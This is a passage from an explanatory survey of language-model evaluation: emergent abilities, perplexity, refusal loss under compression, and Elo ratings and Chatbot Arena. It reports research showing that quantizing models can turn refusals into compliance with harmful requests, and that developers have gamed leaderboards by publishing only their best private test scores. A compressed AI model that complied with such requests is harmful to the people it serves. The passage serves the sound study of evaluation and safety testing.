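Du and colleagues also scored MMLU and C-Eval with the Brier score and the probability of the right option, and the threshold remained. This is strong evidence that the choice of metric does not fully explain sudden abilities, since switching to the Brier score had removed LaMDA's jumps. But the threshold was a bend in the curve, after which scores climbed gradually. The figure of 2.2 also comes from one collection of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so another developer could not use it to predict when an ability will appear.

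A model's structure can impose a threshold too. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval task. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, cannot solve the task at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage hypothesis. The result shows that real thresholds are possible, but not that the abilities in the 2022 collection had one.

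Averaging scores on easy and hard questions can also produce a flat line followed by a sharp rise. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* separates the two groups. As models grew, performance on easy questions rose and then fell, while performance on hard questions did the opposite. These trends canceled out until performance on easy questions began to improve again, at which point the average rose sharply. A developer who plotted the two groups separately might have noticed the changes earlier.

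Averaging over training runs can instead hide jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, mentions that results from runs with different random seeds can fall into two clusters. The average may then rise gradually because more runs acquire the ability, even if each run either has it or lacks it.

### Predicting task performance

Safety planning depends on whether a developer can predict an ability before training the model that will have it. A smooth curve drawn afterwards doesn't show that the developer could have predicted the ability. Wei and colleagues could not predict from the improving loss when the scores would rise. The formula p^L helps only if the developer can predict p for the larger model and knows how its errors cluster.

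Finer measurements may give some warning of sudden abilities. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* reports that small models improve consistently on tasks, but conventional evaluation misses the improvement. However, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found the literature on predicting specific abilities much less conclusive than the literature on predicting loss. Developers want predictions of specific abilities to help them make deployment decisions, and governments want them for regulation.

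Later results have been mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data on how loss relates to task performance. Only 39% of cases closely fitted a linear scaling law, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that training after the main phase, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, can change task performance substantially. A forecast based only on the computing power used in the main phase would miss this change.

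*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula fits every task, because accuracy rises with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and falls on the rest. Its method trains a neural network to predict future accuracy from past accuracy and the model's loss on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a method based on logistic curves. A low average can still hide large errors on a few tasks, and the most important tasks for safety are those where accuracy is about to rise above guessing.

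In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described it as contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. There is a strong case that metrics created or exaggerated some of the best-known jumps, especially in arithmetic, but a much weaker one that developers can therefore predict new abilities.

### Single successes and consistent success

Averages have the opposite problem from exact match, because they can make an unreliable model look dependable. Suppose two models both average 97% on a set of easy questions. One always fails the same 3% of the questions, while the other has a 3% chance of failing any question each time it is asked. If someone asks each question four times, the first model will get all four answers right on 97% of the questions, but the second will do so on only 0.97⁴, or about 89%.

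Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of consistency in 18 models. Their 544 questions are easy for most people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in "families" of four close variants.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. They scored 100% on a lenient measure for families of variants, which requires only one success in four attempts. On a strict measure, which requires consistent success across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. This suggests that the models had the necessary skills but did not apply them reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

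These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

The strict measure is also all-or-nothing, so it can exaggerate progress just as exact match does. If errors are independent, raising single-try accuracy from 97% to 99% raises the chance of four correct answers in a row from 89% to 96%. The strict measure is still more useful for deciding whether to let a model process payments unattended, where one mistake in a hundred may be too many.

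## Perplexity: good prediction as a sign of quality and of safety

The loss that scaling laws predict is the logarithm of perplexity. Unlike BLEU or exact match, perplexity does not require a model to write anything. A researcher takes an existing text and records the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

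Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and their geometric mean, the fourth root of the product, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, so it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to pick from four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

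Two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models split the text into the same tokens. Suppose both models give a sentence a probability of 1 in 2^20. If one model splits the sentence into ten tokens, its perplexity is 2^(20/10) = 4. If the other splits it into five, its perplexity is 2^(20/5) = 16, although both models predicted the sentence equally well. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting bits per character or per byte.

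### A measure of how hard a recognition task is

Frederick Jelinek and colleagues at IBM introduced perplexity in 1977 to measure the difficulty of a speech recognition task. Vocabulary size is a poor guide to difficulty because the words already spoken may rule out most candidates for the next word. *Performance vs. Perplexity*, a page of course notes, gives a perplexity of 12 for requests to an air travel information system with a vocabulary of 1,800 words, and 11 for spoken digits, a task with only 11 words.

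Jelinek described speech recognition as a search for the word sequence W that maximizes

P(A | W) · P(W)

where A is the recorded sound. An acoustic model estimates the first factor, which is how well the sound fits the words. A language model estimates the second, which is how likely a speaker is to say those words at all. The language model does not have to work out what the speaker said. It narrows the choice, and the sound decides among the words that remain.

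Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* (2013) reports an experiment in which Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen changed only the language model in a speech recognizer. The recognizer transcribed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words.

| Language model | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Considers the two preceding words | 58 | 5.1% |
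| Considers the preceding word | 110 | 7.4% |
| Knows only how common each word is | 742 | 32.8% |
| None | 4,987 | 69.2% |

Perplexity was a good guide here because everything else stayed the same, but it is a worse guide across different tasks. In the course notes, broadcast news has a perplexity of 200 to 250 and a word error rate of 20%, while conversational speech has a lower perplexity (100 to 150) but a higher error rate (30%). According to the notes, the main difficulty is usually that likely words sound alike, which perplexity does not measure.

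Perplexity can mislead even on a single task. Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, built two language models for transcribing broadcast news, both with a perplexity of 134.4. The recognizer had a word error rate of 37.9% with one and 39.3% with the other. The two models assigned almost the same range of probabilities to the words in the transcript. Clarkson and Robinson concluded that the difference in error rate came from the probabilities of the other words, which perplexity doesn't measure. A recognizer is more likely to choose a wrong word if the language model assigns it a high probability.

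Across 50 language models, however, perplexity had a correlation of 0.955 with the word error rate. Using the logarithm of perplexity raised the correlation to 0.966, and adding a term for how each model spread its probability over the whole vocabulary raised it only to 0.971. Perplexity therefore separated weak models from strong ones well, but a lower perplexity did not guarantee fewer errors. Clarkson and Robinson had earlier combined several small models in the proportions that gave the lowest perplexity. The combined models had much lower perplexity than the baseline but no lower error rate.

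### From speech recognition to scaling laws

When every model is tested on the same text, a measure of the task's difficulty becomes a measure of the model's quality. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) proposed the Brown Corpus, a widely available collection of English texts, as a standard for tracking progress. Their model needed 1.75 bits per character, equivalent to choosing between 3.4 equally likely characters each time. They hoped others would steadily lower the figure. Their test had no sound recordings, so predicting text had become a goal in itself.

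Neural language models made perplexity even more central, because their main training phase directly minimizes its logarithm. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most common scaling law for this loss:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other values from smaller models. A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant that developers had trained many earlier models on too little data.

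There are good reasons to use loss in such work. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) points out that accuracy on a single task varies a lot between saved versions of a model, especially for small models, while loss is steadier. Lourie and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that supports the finding by Du and colleagues that models with the same loss perform about equally well. In that study, the finding held across architectures and training settings, as long as the training data were the same.

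This is the best defense of perplexity as a measure of quality, but it depends on the condition about training data, and later training can change how models rank. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small. A model with a billion parameters had a loss of 2.609 (a perplexity of about 13.6) at the usual setting and 2.706 (about 15.0) at a much higher one. After further training on reasoning tasks, the version with the higher perplexity did noticeably better.

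### Confidence and correctness

Perplexity is low when a model gives the right tokens a high probability, so people may expect the model with the lower perplexity to be right more often. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, use a simple case to show why this can fail. A model answers questions with two options and always gives its chosen option the same probability, c. If it is right in a share a of cases, then

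log perplexity = −a · log c − (1 − a) · log(1 − c)

The table applies this formula to four invented models.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence (c) | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| B | 95% | 0.999 | 0.346 |
| C | 90% | 0.6 | 0.551 |
| D | 80% | 0.8 | 0.500 |

Model B makes half as many mistakes as model A but has a worse score, because each of its mistakes adds −log 0.001, or 6.9, to the sum. B would need an accuracy of about 95.3% to match A's score. Model D makes twice as many mistakes as model C but has a better score, because C assigns such low probability to its answers even when they are correct.

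Perplexity penalizes B for overconfidence. B's probabilities imply one mistake in 1,000 answers, but it makes one in 20. With a confidence of 0.95, its log perplexity would be 0.199, and it would easily beat A. The penalty is justified if something else uses the probabilities, as a speech recognizer does when it multiplies them by those of the acoustic model. But someone who reads a chatbot's answer usually sees only the words, and would be better off with B.

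Veličković and colleagues also prove a theorem about copying strings of zeros and ones. It applies to decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, if their position embeddings (the numbers that encode where each token is) satisfy a mathematical condition called compactness, as most in common use do. The theorem also assumes that the model always outputs the most probable symbol.

Suppose there is an infinite string whose opening stretches the model copies correctly, however long they are, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than 1/2. Then, for every sufficiently great length, there is another string of that length that the model copies incorrectly, with a log perplexity below

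−log(1 − γ) + ε

where ε can be as small as one likes. If the model is certain about the first string, γ is 0. The log perplexity of the strings it gets wrong then approaches 0, the score for perfect prediction.

The proof uses an earlier result that such a model gives nearly the same output for two inputs of equal length if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of their tokens. If someone flips one bit in a very long string, the model still writes the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The theorem assumes that the software keeps probabilities above a tiny minimum, so one mistake adds a limited amount to the sum, which is then divided by the length of the string. For example, if the model gave the flipped bit a probability of one in a million and each of the other 9,999 bits a probability of 1, the log perplexity would be only 13.8/10,000, or about 0.0014.

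Experiments with a small transformer and with Google's Gemma 3 4B fitted the theorem. The researchers compared strings of zeros with strings that ended in a 1. As the strings got longer, their log perplexities converged, but the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

The theorem does not show how common such strings are. Also, the incorrect copy in the proof has only one wrong bit. Exact match would count this as a complete failure, but many users would not notice it.

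The researchers' other experiment is closer to how developers use perplexity, which is to choose between versions of a model. They trained a transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and saved a version every 100 steps. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, log perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so choosing by perplexity worked well. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities because it was very confident even when it was wrong. This was one small model on an artificial task, but it suggests that perplexity is least reliable for inputs unlike the training data.

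### One token in a thousand

Averaging can hide important mistakes even if a model's confidence is appropriate. Suppose a 1,000-token text about cleaning products includes the warning "do not mix these", and the model's probability for "not" falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Log perplexity rises by log(9)/1,000, or 0.0022, so perplexity rises by about 0.2%. Thirteen such failures in the same text would raise perplexity by about 3%.

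The test text also has to contain the behavior that matters. Engineers who compress models often measure perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but this measurement does not test whether a model would refuse a harmful request.

The perplexity test also supplies the correct preceding tokens at every step, whereas a chatbot has to continue from its own. *CompressionBench* (2026), which tested AI agents at compressing language models, gives this as a reason to check generated answers as well. When perplexity changed only slightly, some answers to programming and trivia questions changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Some of the compressed models wrote programs that repeated themselves or broke off.

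Refusals are especially vulnerable to this problem, because the first few words of an answer can determine whether the model helps or declines. A small change in the probabilities of those words can change the whole answer.

### Refusals after compression

While a chatbot writes, it stores vectors for all the earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In long conversations, this cache takes up a lot of memory, so operators often quantize it, storing its numbers with fewer bits. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested how this affects refusals in 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 1,894 prompts from five test sets. Their main measure was the share of a model's original refusals that turned into compliance when they quantized the cache. A classifier identified the refusals, and in an audit it agreed well with human judgments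 (a kappa of 0.86).

At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's perplexity was only 1.03 times its original value, but the model lost 15.2% of its refusals on 520 harmful requests.

Llama-3.1 lost only 1.7% of its refusals at 3 bits, although its perplexity rose to 31.0, several times its usual level. Perplexity did provide a warning for Qwen-2.5-7B, rising to 1,803 times its original value at 6 bits, where the model's refusals also began to collapse. At 4 bits, the model lost 90.3% of its refusals. No single perplexity limit would have worked for both Mistral and Llama, because any limit strict enough to reject the compressed Mistral would also have rejected the much safer Llama.

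Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou attribute the mismatch to how models represent refusals. Earlier research found that refusal depends on a few directions in a model's internal activations, while perplexity depends on all of them. If the signal in those few directions is only 1% as strong as the average signal, noise at 1% of the average is as strong as the refusal signal. This explanation assumes that the refusal signal is that weak.

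Quantization can produce this kind of noise because a few channels, or components of the stored vectors, have a much wider range of values than the rest. Suppose the widest channel runs from −15 to 15. With 4 bits, the quantizer divides that range into 15 steps of size 2. A channel that runs only from −1 to 1 spans one step and loses nearly all its detail. If refusals depend on such narrow channels, giving small groups of channels their own scales should help. With Gemma-2 at 2 bits, this cut the loss of refusals from about 92% to 2.7%.

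For Qwen, separate scales barely helped, but keeping the first two layers at full precision cut the loss of refusals from 90.3% to 1.9%. So the right repair varied between models, and finding it required testing refusals. The problem also occurred in vLLM, a popular program that companies use to run models, where an 8-bit format made Qwen lose 30.3% of its refusals.

At 2 bits, Yi-9B lost much of its ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones. It complied with many unsafe requests it had previously refused, and it refused 85.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.0%.

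### How to count refusals

An apparent fall in refusals can be a measurement error. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, compressed the cache of a small Qwen model by deleting most of its entries. A search for typical refusal phrases in the model's replies to 200 harmful prompts showed refusals falling from 98.0% to 80.5%, while a trained classifier showed almost no change on the same replies, from 99.0% to 99.5%. A human annotator checked 56 replies on which the methods disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most of these replies were refusals that did not contain a standard phrase.

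The result depended on the prompts and the compression method. With another set of harmful prompts, the classifier also found fewer refusals, 92.5% compared with 97.0%. With a method that more carefully chose which entries to keep, the phrase count did not fall. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou used a classifier, so missed phrases are unlikely to explain their findings.

They could explain part of the damage that Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) found in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* after removing whole layers from four small models. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters included one of 27 phrases. Their safety score averages the refusal rate for unsafe prompts and the compliance rate for harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything scores 0.5. The smallest Llama model kept 75% of its original score of 0.83, but only 39% of its margin above 0.5.

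### Where perplexity ranks models correctly

Perplexity is a better guide to quality when comparing versions of one model that differ mainly in how much random error compression has added. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, compressed the activations of four models in various ways and asked the models factual questions. In 33 of 34 pairs of versions, the version with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more correct answers.

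Perplexity was a poorer guide to the size of the damage. With the best settings, it rose by 6% to 16%, while the number of correct answers fell by 10% to 23%. Rare facts were the most likely to be lost. Compression was six to eight times as likely to remove a fact that none of the other models knew as one that they all knew. Perplexity is an average over ordinary text, which is mostly common words and patterns, so losing a rare fact hardly changes it.

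The ranking could also fail when compression systematically deleted part of the signal. Two versions of a Qwen model had nearly the same perplexity, but one scored 11 percentage points lower on trivia questions. In the lower-scoring version, the quantizer had rounded many small values to zero.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports a similar pattern for definitions of rare words. Perplexity tended to rise with the damage and clearly identified unusable versions, but no perplexity threshold separated versions that could still define the words from those that could not.

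A comparison of 4-bit compression methods suggests that the same distinction matters for safety. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Perplexity | SafetyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
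| Before instruction and safety training | 6.14 | 50.3% |
| After that training, uncompressed | 7.23 | 62.6% |
| Compressed with OSTQuant | 8.29 | 57.5% |
| Compressed with their own method, CAQ | 8.41 | 60.1% |
| Compressed with SpinQuant | 8.57 | 54.9% |
| Compressed with QuaRot | 8.81 | 54.8% |
| Compressed with DuQuant | 9.22 | 51.6% |

The four existing compression methods in the table rank in the same order on perplexity and safety, although Wee and colleagues describe the two as "decoupled". The exceptions are versions in which developers deliberately changed the model's behavior. CAQ, which pulls the compressed model toward the safety-trained version and away from the version before that training, has the best safety score of the compressed models but not the best perplexity. In the first two rows, the version without safety training predicts Wikipedia better than the safety-trained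 version, so choosing between them by perplexity would mean choosing the less safe model.

SafetyBench measures whether a model picks the right answers, not whether it refuses harmful requests. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, November 2026) found that accuracy and compliance with harmful requests can change differently when a model is compressed. The researchers stored the weights of Qwen3-4B in 4 bits and used 300 prompts for each of several tests. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA barely changed, from 51.5% to 51.9%, but compliance rose from 42.7% to 53.7% for deceptive requests and from 14.7% to 19.0% for other unsafe requests. The second increase amounts to 13 prompts and could be due to chance. Another 4-bit method reduced compliance with unsafe requests to 11.0%, so the number of bits alone does not determine the effect.

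### Toxicity and bias

Stable perplexity has sometimes gone together with stable behavior. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested four pruning methods, which remove parameters, and three quantization methods on Llama-2 and Tülu-2 models. Quantization mostly preserved the models' perplexity, toxicity and bias, even at 4 bits per parameter. Pruning began to change their behavior substantially once it had removed about 40% of the parameters. The toxicity tests measured how offensive the models' continuations were, so the findings do not conflict with the later evidence that compression can reduce refusals.

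In the same study, toxicity scores fell almost to zero after heavy pruning with the simplest method because the output was no longer language. The model appeared to improve because it had stopped working, as when gibberish counts as forgetting, but its very high perplexity revealed the problem.

Some safety tools use a model's probabilities more directly. Filters that block prompts with unusually high perplexity can catch strings of gibberish but not attacks written in fluent prose. Other tools test for bias by comparing the probabilities of two sentences. For CrowS-Pairs, a 2020 test, crowdworkers wrote 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences that mention different social groups, with one sentence in each pair meant to be more stereotypical. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, and the ideal is 50%. The test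 scores only the words that the two sentences share, because a rare group name could make a whole sentence improbable.

This assumes that each pair expresses a real stereotype and that the sentences differ in no other relevant way. In a 2021 paper, *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined CrowS-Pairs and three similar tests and found many pairs that failed these conditions. Some expressed no clear stereotype, while others paired groups that were not comparable or changed more than the group. A difference in probability for such a pair is not good evidence of bias.

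Even well-made pairs measure what is probable under a model, which may differ from what the model writes. A model can also write polite text and still make biased choices. In *Beyond Perplexity*, training models to follow instructions cut the toxicity of their output almost to zero. But on questions that required a choice between social groups, the 13-billion-parameter model's bias score was higher with this training (8.4) than without it (7.2).

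## Elo ratings: one number for strength

BLEU, exact match and perplexity score a model against a fixed text, while a rating system needs only a record of who beat whom. This suits chatbot evaluation, because people who would struggle to grade an answer from 1 to 10 can often say which of two answers they prefer.

The method comes from chess. In 1929 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out how to estimate players' strength from tournaments in which not everyone plays everyone else. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952 for experiments that compare items in pairs, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model. In 1960 the US Chess Federation adopted a rating system based on a very similar idea, developed by Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess player.

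### Strength and odds

In the Bradley-Terry model, each competitor i has a positive strength πᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A competitor with a strength of 3 therefore beats one with a strength of 1 in three games out of four. An Elo rating R expresses strength on a logarithmic scale, where R is 400 · log₁₀ π plus a constant. The formula then becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

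| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Predicted share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

A draw counts as half a win for each side.

Only differences between Elo ratings matter, as Kargi and Salinas (2026) point out in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*. Adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction. A chatbot's rating of 1500 therefore doesn't show how good its answers are, and if all chatbots became less truthful to the same degree, their ratings might not change. Researchers have also used Elo ratings to forecast whether weaker AI systems could oversee stronger ones.

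### Updates, fits and baselines

Elo's system changes a player's rating after every game:

new rating = old rating + K · (result − predicted result)

K sets how fast ratings move. Suppose K is 32 and two players who start at 1500 play each other twice, winning one game each. The winner of the first game rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484. The first winner is now the favorite, so that player drops 17.5 points after losing the second game and ends at 1498.5, while the other ends at 1501.5. The player who won last has the higher rating even though their records are identical.

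Giving recent games more weight makes sense for people, who improve and decline. A chatbot with fixed parameters does not change, so the order of its games should not matter. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a platform where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, removes the effect of order by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once. The fit finds the ratings that make those results most probable. With these ratings, each competitor's predicted total score equals its actual total. The "Elo" scores on chatbot leaderboards are often Bradley-Terry ratings converted to Elo's scale.

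A win rate against one baseline is simpler than an Elo rating. The benchmark AlpacaEval, for example, has a model judge compare each chatbot's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo. Adding a chatbot takes one match instead of a match against every other chatbot, but the result depends on the baseline. Against a baseline 800 points weaker, a model should win 99.0% of comparisons and a model 100 points better should win 99.4%, so telling them apart would take thousands of comparisons. Against a baseline as strong as the first model, they would win 50% and 64%.

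### What chess supplies

Chess suits these calculations unusually well. Everyone plays the same game under rules that don't change, so the rating describes skill at one contest. Checkmate settles a game without relying on anyone's opinion. Players also meet many opponents, which links all their results.

For chatbots, the prompts serve as the rules of the game, and they change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of answers. Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, while the share in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50%.

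A changing mix of tasks does more harm when models leave the site. Of 243 public models, Singh and colleagues count 205 that the site had nearly stopped showing without telling their developers, far more than the 47 on its official list of retired models. In a simulation with four models, model D usually lost to model B on one kind of task and beat it on another. When D was retired before the second kind became common, its record included the losses but not the later wins, and the final ranking of all four models changed.

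The rules of chess determine who wins a game, but a person or a model has to judge the quality of an essay or a piece of advice. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses model judges, Kargi and Salinas report that replacing the judge cut the win rate of Google's Gemini-2.5 from 79.0% to 49.1% and moved it from second place to eighth. The published margins of error were only about two points because they accounted for the choice of prompts but not the choice of judge.

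A chatbot's strength also varies by task. Suppose one model beats another on 80% of coding prompts but only 30% of writing prompts. If half the prompts are about coding, it wins 55% of the time and ranks higher. If only a fifth are, it wins 40% of the time and ranks lower. Neither ranking is wrong, but each depends on what a particular group of users asks about. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

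The condition about opponents is easier to meet, because whoever runs the comparison can choose the pairings. But if models in two groups are never compared with each other, or one group wins every such comparison, no single set of finite ratings fits best. Singh and colleagues warn that retiring many models could split a leaderboard into such groups.

### Cycles

Rating each competitor with a single number also assumes transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C more often than A beats B or B beats C.

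Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Each player wins 70% of games against one opponent and 30% against the other, which averages 50%. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore rates all three equal and predicts 50% for every pairing. Each prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points, and collecting more results will only narrow the confidence intervals around the equal ratings.

If an exact copy of C joins and every pair plays equally often, B gains a second opponent it usually beats, and A gains a second opponent it usually loses to. The fitted ratings then put B about 70 points above A, which implies that B will win 60% of their games, although B still wins only 30%. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), by David Balduzzi and colleagues, points out that when Elo ratings are used to test AI systems, they cannot represent cycles, and that copies of a task or a competitor can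 change a ranking. The paper proposes a way of weighting results that copies do not affect.

Duplicate prompts are common. Singh and colleagues found that removing duplicates and near-duplicates reduced the Arena traffic they received by 20% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month.

Even in chess, program A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) rated chess programs by their results against a leading chess engine, Stockfish, with its strength limited to a rating of 2000. One of Badanin's own programs was rated 1890, and two others, Otter and ChessLFM, were rated 2021 and 2001. These ratings predict that Badanin's program would score 32% against Otter and 35% against ChessLFM, but it scored 56% and 57.5% over 1,000 games against each.

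With Otter included, the results form a circle. Otter scored about 53% against the limited Stockfish, which scored about 65% against Badanin's program, which scored 56% against Otter. The limited Stockfish plays strong moves and inserts deliberate mistakes, so a rating earned against it partly reflects how well a program handles that unusual style, and a rating earned against any other single baseline could be skewed in the same way.

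Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles among 20 chatbots on AlpacaEval's prompts. They took three chatbots at a time and checked whether a judge's preferences on each prompt were consistent. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%. This was partly because judges favored answers based on their position in the prompt, but GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes inconsistent even when the order didn't affect its choices.

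Averaged over all the prompts, the main test showed no cycles between whole chatbots, but the margins were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude-3-Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude-3-Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Small discrepancies like this affected the rankings. When each of the 20 chatbots took a turn as the baseline, only 20% of them kept the same place in every ranking. Some of this movement is probably chance, since chatbots of similar strength can easily swap places, but a published ranking against one baseline doesn't show any of it.

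Chatbots select tokens at random, which creates a subtler problem. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) compared the usual procedure, in which each model draws its own random numbers, with one in which all models share them. They proved that the two procedures can produce different rankings of three or more models from pairwise comparisons, even with unlimited data.

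Win rates can shift with how answers are paired, even when the quality of each model's answers stays the same. Suppose two models each give a poor, a fair and a good answer equally often. If they sample with separate random numbers, each wins a third of the comparisons and they tie in the rest. If they share random numbers, the second model might give a fair answer whenever the first gives a poor one, a good answer whenever the first gives a fair one, and a poor answer whenever the first gives a good one. The second model then wins two comparisons out of three, although it still gives each kind of answer equally often.

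### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in April 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations should not affect it. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

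Chatbot Arena first published Elo scores calculated one vote at a time, then switched to a Bradley-Terry fit, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, consider better for statistical estimation. They also report that public votes agreed well with expert raters' votes. This agreement supports using the votes to measure which answer people prefer, but not whether that answer is true or harmless. Voters may also become more demanding over time, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) suggests.

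The leaderboard became the most prominent ranking of chatbots, which gave developers a reason to optimize for it. Singh and colleagues found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions and published only one version's score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. Several of the researchers behind the study work at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard.

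Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high. If a developer submits 27 identical versions and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A standard error of 10 points is roughly what the site's margins of error imply for models with few votes. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

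Arena, as the operators now call the site, replied that the margins of error for the two copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only the higher score. The size of the advantage matters more, and Singh and colleagues describe it inconsistently, giving a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that any such figure depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

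An 11-point lead predicts winning 51.6% of votes, which hardly any user would notice. It can still decide who gets to announce first place.

Real versions of a model also differ in quality, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, both finalists in the company's internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Choosing the higher-scoring version is reasonable if users want what Arena's voters want. But when the developer uses the votes to choose a version, that version's score becomes weaker evidence about anything else.

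The same concern applies to training. Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures and measured its win rate against a Llama model on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from Arena's users. They also tested its general knowledge with MMLU's exam questions.

| Share of Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
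| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

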